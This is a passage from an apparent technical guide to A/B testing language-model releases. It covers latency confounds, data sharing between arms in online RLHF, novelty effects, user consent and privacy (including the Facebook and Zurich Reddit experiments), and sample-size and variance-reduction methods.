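A side-by-side comparison can hide differences in speed by showing both replies at once. In separate arms, users experience the difference, and it can be mistaken for a difference in quality. Composer's A/B test had this problem because its waiting time fell by a tenth. Taobao Live's team measured the new model's speed in a replay of 100 requests (the median was 3.4 seconds) but didn't compare the speed of the two arms. If the new avatar answered sooner, its speed may account for some of the extra page views.

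The team should remove a speed difference between variants only if it won't last after release. If the new model is slower because it reasons for longer, users will still have to wait after release, so the test should include the delay. If it is faster only because a small arm has spare servers, the team should equalise the load.

When the new model is slower than the old one, a third arm can show how much the delay affects satisfaction. Suppose the old model answers in three seconds and satisfies 80% of users, while the new model takes five seconds and satisfies 79%. The third arm delays the old model's answers to five seconds, and 77% of users are satisfied. The delay therefore lowers satisfaction by three points, and the new model's answers raise it by two. Making the new model faster could turn the loss into a gain.

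Selecting only responses that took equally long does not make the comparison between two models fair. Hard questions and long answers take more time, so the responses selected from each model would probably answer different kinds of request.

### When both arms train on the same data

So far the variants have been frozen, but in online RLHF they may keep learning during the test. If all the feedback goes into one training set, each variant also learns from the other's users, and comparing them no longer shows what would happen if the company released either one alone.

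Suppose a model can explain code line by line, which satisfies 60% of users, or start with a summary, which satisfies 70%. Two variants of the model both use line-by-line explanations at first. Variant A tries the other style in 10% of its responses. It learns that summaries work better, switches to them for 90% of responses, and satisfies 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69% of users. Variant B always uses the style with the best record so far.

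| | Trained on its own users | Trained on everyone's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Variant A (explores) | 69% | 69% |
| Variant B (never explores) | 60% | 70% |

On its own, B would never try a summary. With shared data, it learns from A's users that summaries are better, without showing anyone the worse style. In the test, B scores one point higher than A, although on its own it would score nine points lower. If the company releases B, users will still get summaries, but B won't find the next improvement.

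*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this symbiosis bias and reports signs of it in a large recommendation system. In some countries, a new algorithm recommended more recent content. People in countries that kept the old algorithm also viewed more recent content, and the increase was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of the countries that had the new one. This correlation between countries could have other causes, but it fits the mechanism.

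The bias can reverse the ranking of variants. In *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, Jeunen (2023) simulated five methods for choosing which of 11 items to recommend. With pooled data, methods that never explored did very well. When each method learned only from its own users, a method that explores according to its uncertainty did best, and one that explores at random moved from last place to second. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved for several standard algorithms that sharing data reverses the ranking when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it explores too much.

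A small arm can suffer from a different bias. If 5% of users have the new variant, about 95% of the pooled feedback is about the old variant's responses. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report that several changes at the games platform Roblox showed little or no gain in A/B tests but did better after launch. They suggest including a stage with a 50/50 split. They give no figures, and other changes can affect a before-and-after comparison, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised test.

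### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to freeze both variants. Alternatively, each variant can train only on its own users' feedback, or on all users' feedback with weights that correct for which variant it came from. To set the weights, a classifier estimates how likely each example is to have come from each variant. Suppose users are split evenly, and summaries make up 30% of the new variant's responses and 10% of the old one's. Summaries then make up 20% of the pooled data. Giving them a weight of 1.5 when training the new variant and 0.5 when training the old one restores the original shares.

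*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) compared these methods in a simulated video service. Each test had 1.28 million users and compared two slightly different formulas for ranking videos. The first two columns of figures below show the average error in the estimated effect on viewing time and how much that estimate varied over 100 repeats. The last column shows how often A/A tests found a significant difference, across three metrics.

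| Training during the test | Average error | Spread | False positives in A/A tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled feedback | −0.059 | 0.009 | 4–7% |
| None (frozen models) | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Own users only | +0.008 | 0.042 | 60–94% |
| Weighted feedback | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9–45% |

Separate training removed most of the bias but made ordinary significance tests unreliable. Two models trained on different feedback differ by chance, and adding users doesn't average this out because everyone in an arm uses the same model. The usual formula ignores this variation, so it gave a standard error of 0.008 when the real spread was 0.042. Separate training also leaves each variant with less data, and with an 80/20 split, one would learn from four times as much as the other. Brennan and colleagues describe how to fix this imbalance by comparing two equal arms and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

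Weighting had the least bias, but it may work less well for language models. If the models' writing styles differ enough for the classifier to always identify which model produced an example, the other arm's examples get a weight of zero, and weighting becomes the same as separate training.

A compromise is to keep examples from the other arm only when the two models would have acted similarly on them. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn et al., 2026) tested this at Dable, a Korean advertising company. The researchers first ran the new model alone for two days to obtain a reference, which later averaged 19.6 per click in local currency. Versions trained on pooled and separate data averaged 9.7 and 10.7, while two versions trained on filtered data came closer to the reference, at 20.0 and 24.9. But the confidence interval for the 24.9 figure runs from 11 to 131, so the live test gives little evidence about which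 method is best.

Assigning whole countries or customer companies also helps if people learn little from the other arm's feedback, but it leaves fewer units to compare.

For most language-model releases, freezing the variants during the test is the best choice. Freezing produced an error in Si's simulation because he wanted to measure each variant's effect including what it would learn after launch, which a company choosing between two finished checkpoints doesn't need to know. A company choosing between training methods has to let the variants learn during the test. In that case, separate training with several independently trained models per arm is more trustworthy, though expensive.

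If a team can't avoid pooling, Li and colleagues suggest watching the average result for all users during the ramp-up. It should rise as more users move to the apparent winner. If it falls, the winner may have depended on the other variant's exploration. A fall is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove this, because the average can also fall when the season changes or when people who switched variants keep their old habits.

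### Novelty, duration and holdouts

Users often try a new model more when it first appears, and this novelty effect fades. Suppose a new model increases messages per user by 6% in the first week, 2% in the second and 1% in each later week. A two-week test will show a 4% gain, but the average over a year will be about 1.1%. Habit can have the opposite effect, because people who have learned how to phrase requests for the old model may do worse with the new one until they adjust.

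To detect either pattern, the team can plot the difference between arms by the number of days since each user entered the test. Calendar dates are less useful because the ramp-up keeps adding new users. The plot should include everyone assigned and count those who left as inactive. If it includes only users still active in week four, a variant that drives away its unhappiest users will appear to improve.

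A test should run for a whole number of weeks, since people ask for different things at weekends. Two weeks is a reasonable minimum for a product that people use daily. Delayed outcomes make the test longer. If the main metric is whether code survives for seven days, a test that admits users for 14 days needs 21 days to finish.

Some effects take months to appear, such as users relying on the model more or slowly losing trust in it. To measure them, a company can keep a randomly chosen 1% or 2% of users on the old version when it releases the new one to everyone else. This holdout also checks the combined effect of many releases. Ten releases that each showed a 1% gain should compound to about 10.5%. If other users are only 4% ahead of the holdout, the individual tests overstated the gains, or the gains faded or overlapped.

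A holdout is especially useful for a model that changes every few hours. But it means running an old model for months and giving some users a version the company believes is worse. The company can limit this by replacing the group every few months, though measuring long-term effects then has to start over with each new group. Safety fixes should reach the holdout immediately, even if they spoil the comparison.

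## Consent, risk and privacy before a test begins

Even if an A/B test is well designed, the company may have good reason not to run it. Its users have usually not agreed to take part. Whether that is acceptable depends on how each variant might affect them, who they are, and what happens to their conversations afterwards.

### The case for testing without asking

Companies often change their models and rarely ask users first. When a company releases a new version to everyone, all its users are exposed to unknown effects without having consented, and there is no comparison group for measuring those effects. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) write that the world outside experiments is often just "the A condition of an A/B test that was never ...".

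Suppose a product has a million users, and one in 1,000 makes a serious complaint in a typical month. A new version doubles that rate. If everyone gets it, complaints rise from 1,000 to 2,000, and the company may attribute the increase to a busy month. If 50,000 randomly chosen users get it, about 100 of them complain, when about 50 would have complained with the old version. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, and the new version has led about 50 extra people to complain instead of 1,000.

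Meyer and colleagues describe a test by Pearson, an education company, that drew public criticism when the media reported it. Pearson randomised students at different schools to teaching software with or without encouraging messages. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have followed its instincts and given the messages to everyone.

This argument assumes that the company would otherwise release one of the variants untested. It works well for a choice between two finished checkpoints, but it doesn't cover a variant that nobody intends to release, or the exploratory responses that users see in online RLHF because their feedback will be informative. It also justifies only the random assignment. Keeping what users write and training on it needs a separate justification.

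### What users lose when nobody asks

A user who doesn't know about a test can't decline it, except by leaving the product. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* reports that a sizable share of the public seems unaware of such experiments, and that some people consistently prefer to be left out of them.

The risk also depends on the subject of the conversation. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the risk of A/B tests as usually minimal, because most compare types of message or details of format. For sensitive topics, or methods that people might consider manipulative, it recommends a setting where researchers can ask for consent or explain the test afterwards. A chatbot company can't easily separate low-risk tests from sensitive ones, because the same variant may write spreadsheet formulas for one user and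 answer another whose mother has just died.

Average satisfaction can hide harm to users in crisis. Suppose a warmer variant raises satisfaction by two points for most users but lowers it by 40 points for the 0.5% who are in crisis. In a test arm of 50,000 users, 250 would be in crisis, yet average satisfaction would still rise by about 1.8 points. Some of the 250 may even report being satisfied, because a person in distress can like a response that makes things worse. Lawsuits over GPT-4o have raised this concern.

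Professionals have a different complaint. They need their tools to behave the same way from one day to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it describes what it intends to do before it edits any code, so that the programmer can correct it. In March 2026, a user noticed that these plans had become terse, discovered that Anthropic had put the account in an A/B test, and objected publicly that a paid professional tool shouldn't change like this without notice or a way to opt out.

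The engineer who ran the test replied that they had expected shorter plans to make people hit their usage limits less often while their work turned out about as good. The user and a few thousand others got the strictest of several variants, which limited plans to 40 lines. Early results showed little effect on usage limits, and the engineer ended the test.

Programmers use the plan to supervise the agent, and tracking how often they hit usage limits won't show that a 40-line plan keeps them from doing this properly. They may also waste an afternoon looking for the fault in their own settings. The test could cause these problems even though a 40-line plan is hardly dangerous and the engineer had a clear hypothesis. Telling programmers about the test would have had little effect on the results. Companies often worry that people who know about a test will behave differently, but knowing that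 plans might be shorter would hardly change how often someone hits a usage limit.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute about consent in online testing concerns a one-week experiment on Facebook in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether the emotions in friends' posts affected what 689,003 people wrote. The software hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. Depending on the user's ID, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the news feed. Each group had its own control group, for which the software hid a similar share of posts at random. A word-counting program classified the posts, so the researchers read none of them.

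When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Participants who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people.

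That is a tiny average effect, and counting words is a crude way to measure mood. But the researchers didn't know the size of the effect in advance, and they had hypothesized that hiding cheerful posts would make people less cheerful. The only inclusion criterion mentioned in the paper is using Facebook in English, which would not have excluded teenagers or people with depression.

The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they signed up. After public criticism, PNAS, which had published the paper, issued an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out. This understates the problem, because someone who accepts a general data policy has not agreed to let researchers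 hide friends' good news in an experiment.

### Do people object to testing or to the variants?

Meyer and colleagues suspected that people often object to testing itself. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, each person read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Someone in charge either introduced policy A for everyone, did the same with policy B, or randomly assigned people to A or B to compare them. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges averaged 3.93 and putting up posters averaged 4.35, but testing badges against posters averaged only 2.74. Healthcare staff reacted much as the general public did.

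People's explanations were inconsistent. In the four experiments for which the researchers classified comments, 18% of those judging a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging an untested policy, even though nobody had consented to the policy either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Imagine a test that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% can't have dairy and a different 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert alone is unacceptable to 30%, but the test is unacceptable to 60%. Nobody needs to dislike testing for this to happen. The results that Meyer and colleagues published for seven other scenarios fit this account quite well:

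| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | A and B added | Object to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
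| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

Adding the two shares gives an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody objects to both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues made a more careful estimate of how people would rate whichever policy they liked less. That rating averaged 3.44 across the seven scenarios, compared with 3.48 for the tests. *Critical condition* (2020), by the same three researchers, looked at company decisions in particular. In its six studies, when people accepted all the policies being tested, they also accepted the test, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent.

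Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people each rate two policies and an A/B test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the average rating for the test was lower than the average for each person's less-liked policy. About 24% of participants objected to the test but to neither policy, which the dessert argument can't explain. Although 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

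Researchers still disagree about whether people are generally averse to testing. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, with participants from more countries. An exact repeat of one earlier study found the same aversion, but six versions with changed wording and questions found no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the six versions changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered, and that some measures in those versions did show aversion.

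Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people about medical and public health trials. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the trial below both of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was lowest for trials of new drugs and vaccines against COVID-19, perhaps because it was clear that experts did not yet know the answer.

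A sizable minority probably dislikes random testing itself, though the share varies with the subject and the wording. Most of the scenarios were medical, so the closest guide to product tests is *Critical condition*, which found that people's reactions depended on the least acceptable variant. A team should therefore ask whether it would be willing to give each variant to everyone and explain why. Admitting that it doesn't know which variant is better may also help. People's reactions don't show when a test is permissible, because they can accept a test that harms them or object to one that protects them.

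### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

One case shows how badly a test can go wrong even with formal approval. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), a summary by University of Zurich researchers, describes how their accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025 without disclosing that AI had written the replies.

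The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the model was given only the post. In the second, it was also given a profile of the person who wrote the post. The third used a version of the model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The profile contained the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model inferred from their last 100 posts and comments.

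| Source of the reply | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| Post and personal profile | 18% | 13–25% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

These figures come from 478 posts, because the researchers discarded the 55% that people later deleted. The comparison with human commenters wasn't randomised either, so "three to six times as persuasive" is less certain than it looks. The clearer result is that profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, gained only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

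The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every comment for harmful content. Accounts still posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first.

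The university at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal, though its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that after Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and contact with online communities before future studies.

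Chatbot users at least know that they are talking to an AI, but a company may also be tempted to infer their traits or to argue that asking for consent would spoil the result. The company usually has alternatives. OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, so it didn't need to experiment on the people who wrote them. When a question does need live users who don't know the details, the company can ask them to consent to a kind of test rather than to the specific one. People can agree in advance to have certain things kept from them without knowing what those things are. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article takes this idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who applied it to war plans. A company could recruit a panel of adults who agree to undisclosed tests for a year and get an explanation after each one.

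### Which rules apply

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human subjects, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that tests its own product with its own money usually doesn't have to follow the rule, and Verma notes that Facebook had no obligation to do so. A company may have to comply if a university takes part or if it wants to publish in a journal that requires compliance. Maryland law also extends the federal rules to privately funded research.

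Even where the Common Rule applies, a review board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers should also inform participants afterwards where appropriate. "Minimal risk" means that the expected harm is no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. Vogt and colleagues note that boards usually grant waivers for low-risk trials that compare ordinary practices. A company that follows this standard voluntarily therefore doesn't need to show a consent form before every test.

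The EU's AI Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025, with no exception for A/B tests. A variant that shortens ordinary answers doesn't come close to violating them, but one that plays on a lonely user's fear of abandonment to keep them from leaving might.

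The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, in real-world conditions before they go on the market. A team using it must submit a test plan to the authorities, get informed consent in most cases, and normally finish within six months. Most tests of a general chatbot or coding assistant fall outside this procedure. The procedure was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main obligations for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, so a team building such a system should check the current dates.

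### Training on what users write

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for using personal data, and mentioning the use in a privacy policy isn't enough. Companies that train on conversations often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to identify a lawful interest, show that they need the data, and weigh their interest against users' rights and reasonable expectations. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that this basis can cover developing AI models, depending on the case. Users have a right to object. If a company relies on consent instead, users must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

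Health data needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent. This is difficult for a chatbot because users mention their illnesses without being asked. They also paste in emails from colleagues and relatives, who have no opt-out setting.

In late 2025, the large consumer chatbots trained on conversations unless the user prevented it:

| Personal accounts | Default | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|
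| ChatGPT | On | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Claude | User asked to choose, with the switch already on | Switch it off when asked or later in settings |
| Gemini | On for adults | Switch off the saving of activity |

All three companies excluded business customers by default. If users allowed training, Anthropic kept their data for up to five years; otherwise, it normally kept it for 30 days. Once human reviewers had seen a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Cursor offered a privacy mode that kept users' code out of training. Companies change these settings often, so anyone relying on them should check the current privacy policy.

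OpenAI warned on its help pages that if users rated a response, it might train on the whole conversation, even if they had opted out of training. A user who clicks thumbs down on a poor answer about a biopsy could therefore give the company everything they wrote in that conversation. The interface should show this warning before it sends the rating.

Opting out of training doesn't normally take someone out of A/B tests. A company can assign a user to a variant and count their return visits without training on anything they write. Users need separate, clearly worded choices about training and A/B tests.

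Removing a conversation's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the conversation from a database. Each training example slightly changes many weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so no part of the model corresponds to one user's data. The only sure method is to return to a version saved before the data arrived and repeat the training without it. For a model that updates every five hours, removing data after a month means repeating about 144 updates. In online RLHF, even retraining does not remove the influence completely, because the remaining feedback includes users' reactions to responses that the data helped to shape.

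Faster methods try to adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. It is hard to check whether they worked, because a model that no longer repeats a sentence in response to one prompt may still repeat it in response to another. A team can prepare for withdrawals by training ten reward models, each on data from a different tenth of the users, and averaging their scores. When someone withdraws, the team has to retrain only one reward model, although any policy already trained on the averaged scores will still be influenced by that person's data.

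A simpler measure is to wait, say, 30 days before training on a conversation, so that users can delete it before it affects a model. This rules out a five-hour training cycle. A company that prefers speed should tell users plainly that withdrawing will keep their data out of future training but won't remove its effect on existing models.

### A review before launch

The person proposing a test can answer the following questions on one page.

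| Question | Go ahead if |
|---|---|
| Does the test need live users? | Logs, paid testers or simulations can't answer the question |
| Is any variant worse on safety? | Every variant has passed the checks for a full release, and nobody on the team believes one is less safe |
| What is the worst likely outcome for one user? | It is no worse than the ordinary risks of using the product |
| Who should be excluded? | The software excludes known or likely minors, and people in distress get a vetted model |
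| What do users know? | The product tells them that it runs tests, and the company will publish what it tested |
| Can they leave? | An opt-out exists, works at once and costs them no features |
| What does the company keep? | It has set a retention period and respects each user's choice about training |
| Who can stop the test? | A named person is on call and has written limits |

Seeing no serious harm in an early stage is weak evidence that the risk is minimal. If 3,000 people use a variant and none is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit, or 1,000 people among a million users. The team therefore needs to look for serious harms in offline tests before it shows a variant to anyone.

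Minors are fairly simple to exclude because the software can use account details and age estimates before it assigns anyone to an arm. Distress usually shows only during a conversation. Both arms should then pass the conversation to the same vetted model, and the analysis should keep the user in their original arm, as it does after a failed request. This means the test doesn't measure how the new variant treats people in distress. The company has to learn that in other ways, for example by having clinicians judge the variant's responses to written cases. Until it has, it should keep passing these conversations to the vetted model, even after release.

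A general notice can still be useful. A settings page can list what kinds of changes the company is testing, such as length or tone, without revealing who has which variant. For professional tools, the company should also show a version number and let customers keep a fixed version throughout a project. People who opt out beforehand never enter the test, so its results describe only those who stayed in. The team should count how many people opt out of each arm during the test. If 2% of users leave the new variant this way and only 0.5% leave the old one, the new variant has a problem even if its remaining users seem happier.

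The harm thresholds for stopping a test should be separate from the statistical rule for ending it. After one confirmed case of dangerous medical advice caused by a variant, the team should pause that arm the same day, regardless of the main metric. The team should also watch support messages and public complaints. In the Claude Code case, the downside for users became known through a public post.

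The reviewer should not report to anyone whose bonus depends on the launch. An internal reviewer, as in Meta's study of models trained on heart reactions, is quick and knows the product, but works for the company that wants the result. An outside committee can also miss obvious problems, as Zurich's experience with a fake rape survivor on r/ChangeMyView shows. Members of that forum would probably have spotted the problem quickly, so it helps to include users in the review. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* makes this case for social media experiments, noting that researchers can act in good faith, get approval and still run into ethical trouble.

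A reviewer can approve routine tests in advance as a class, such as comparisons of two checkpoints that have passed the same safety checks. Tests involving memory, emotional tone or persuasion should get an individual review. If a test involves deceiving people or inferring sensitive traits, the company should run it only with people who have agreed to take part. For a model that updates every few hours, the reviewer can approve the reward, the data, the automatic checks and the share of users who get each new version first. Any change to one of these needs a new review.

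## How many users a test needs and when to stop it

Once a reviewer has approved a test, the team has to decide how many users to include and how long to run it. With too few users, chance can hide a real improvement. If the team stops as soon as the dashboard shows a significant gain, it will often release a variant that is no better than the old one.

### Sample size for two rates

Suppose 5% of responses get a thumbs up, and the team hopes that a new model will raise this by 1% in relative terms, to 5.05%. Let p be the current rate, δ the difference between the rates and n the number of responses per arm. If the responses are independent, the measured difference has a standard error of

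√(2p(1 − p)/n)

The usual test counts a difference as significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short half the time. To detect it in 80% of tests, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a measurement falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth only 20% of the time. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

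n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p(1 − p) is 0.0475 and δ is 0.0005, so each arm needs about 3.0 million responses. Larger gains need far fewer:

| Relative gain sought | New thumbs-up rate | Responses per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.05% | 2,980,000 |
| 2% | 5.10% | 745,000 |
| 5% | 5.25% | 119,000 |
| 10% | 5.50% | 30,000 |

Halving the gain a test must detect quadruples the number of responses it needs. Rare signals also require more responses. If only 0.6% of responses got a thumbs up, detecting a relative gain of 1% would take about 26 million responses per arm.

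The team should set δ to the smallest gain that would justify a release. If an optimistic team plans for a 2% gain and the true gain is 1%, the test has only a 29% chance of detecting it.

### Many responses from one user

These figures assume independent responses, but some people click thumbs up often and others never do. Twenty responses to one person therefore give less information than one response to each of twenty people. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, a guide to methods used at Microsoft, give the factor by which this raises the variance. With m responses per user and a correlation of ρ between responses from the same user, the design effect is

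1 + (m − 1)ρ

The factor is 1 if ρ is 0 and m if ρ is 1, in which case a user's later responses add no information to the first.

With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The test for a 1% gain then needs 8.6 million responses per arm, from 432,000 users instead of 149,000. A team that ignores the design effect will underestimate its standard errors by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 2.9), and about 25% of its tests of identical variants will show a significant difference.

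Running the test longer with the same users helps only up to a point. At this correlation, 20 responses from one user are worth about seven independent ones, and 100 are worth about nine. No number of responses from one user would be worth more than ten, so it is better to add users.

The simple formula requires everyone to have the same number of responses. In practice, some users write hundreds of messages and others write two. The delta method handles this by treating the thumbs-up rate as a ratio of two averages, thumbs up per user and responses per user. The calculation for one arm is short:

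1. For each user, multiply the number of responses by the arm's overall rate, and subtract the result from the user's thumbs up. At an overall rate of 5%, someone with 11 thumbs up on 100 responses gets 11 − 5 = 6.
2. Find the standard deviation of these numbers across users.
3. Divide it by the average number of responses per user and by the square root of the number of users.

If the standard deviation is 2.0 and 100,000 users average 20 responses each, the standard error is 0.032 percentage points. Treating the two million responses as independent would give 0.015 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between arms is the square root of the sum of the arms' squared standard errors.

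Deng and colleagues checked the delta method on simulated data from 1,000 users whose activity varied widely. The true standard error was 0.0090. The delta method gave 0.0091, and the calculation that assumed independence gave 0.0052.

The bootstrap is slower but needs no formula. The software draws users at random with replacement until it has as many as the original arm had, keeps all of each user's responses together, and recalculates the metric. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. This interval can be too narrow with few users. In another simulation by Deng and colleagues, 95% bootstrap intervals for a 95th percentile, a common measure of slow responses, contained the true value only 86% to 90% of the time with 100 users, but 94% to 95% with 1,000.

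The team also has to choose between averaging over responses and averaging each user's own rate. In the simulated data with 1,000 users, the rate was 67% over responses but about 48% over users, because heavy users had higher rates. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) cites a report from the search company Yandex that the two averages can move in different directions. For example, a model that pleases a few very active programmers and annoys everyone else would raise the average over responses and lower the average over users. The average over users is usually the better measure of how many people benefit, and the team should choose it before seeing the results.

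### Using behaviour from before the test

Much of the noise comes from lasting differences between people, and their past behaviour reveals some of these. CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data) uses it to adjust each arm's average:

adjusted average = Ȳ − θ(X̄ − X̄ₐₗₗ), where θ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X)

Y is the metric during the test, X is usually the same metric before it, and X̄ₐₗₗ is the average of X over everyone in the test. Suppose users in the new arm kept an average of 10.4 edits a week before the test and 11.0 during it, while users in the old arm kept 10.0 and 10.2. The raw gain is 0.8 edits. If θ is 0.8, the 0.4 difference between the arms before the test accounts for 0.32 of that gain, so the adjusted gain is 0.48.

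The adjustment doesn't bias the result, because random assignment makes the arms' past averages equal apart from chance. It multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between past and present behaviour. In the thumbs-up example, if users also rated 20 responses each before the test and their habits haven't changed, r is about 0.69. The adjustment then cuts the requirement from 432,000 users per arm to about 227,000. If r were 0.3, it would cut the number of users by only 9%.

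*Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) points out that many tests have no useful earlier data. New users have no history, and a new feature's metric has no earlier values. The team must also take X from data collected before the test starts. Adjusting for something the variant can change, such as messages sent in the first week of the test, may remove part of the effect the team is trying to measure.

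CUPED can make a result noisier if the software calculates a single θ for the whole sample. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that adjusting this way more than tripled the standard errors in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In a 99/1 split, the large arm almost entirely determines θ, but most of the noise comes from the small arm, where past and present data may be related differently. The paper recommends a separate θ for each arm. In a test with several new variants, X̄ₐₗₗ should still come from all the arms together.

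### When two variants would do the same thing

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, proposes reducing noise by using the overlap between the variants. Suppose two recommendation systems would both have shown a user the same film. Whether the user watches it can't help us tell the systems apart, but the ordinary comparison still counts it. With a 50/50 split, Jeunen's method multiplies each outcome by the weight

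w = 2(π₁ − π₀)/(π₁ + π₀)

where π₁ and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and old variants would take the action the user saw. If they are equal, the weight is zero. If only the new variant could have taken the action, the weight is 2, and if only the old one could have, it is −2. When the variants never overlap, averaging the weighted outcomes gives the ordinary difference between arms.

If each system always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the two agree 90% of the time, only a tenth of the outcomes count and the variance falls by about 90%. Jeunen proves that the method never has a higher variance than the ordinary comparison, provided a suitable constant is subtracted from every outcome. So far, the evidence that it works in practice comes only from simulations.

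The method is a poor fit for language models. It requires both models to have a similar probability of writing a given long response, even if they almost never write the same one, and small differences between token probabilities multiply over a response. Suppose one model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability 2% higher than the other does. The whole response is then about 52 times as probable under the first model, its weight is close to 2, and the variance falls by only 7%. At a difference of 0.1% per token, the variance would fall by 99%, but few teams need to test models that similar.

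Long time scales are another problem. If the metric is whether a user returns after two weeks, the relevant action is everything the model wrote to that user, and differences in token probabilities multiply over thousands of tokens. Jeunen acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that existing approximations may help, but doesn't test them on language models. The method is more promising for narrow decisions with immediate outcomes, such as which of five tools to call or whether to show a code suggestion.

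### What happens when a team peeks

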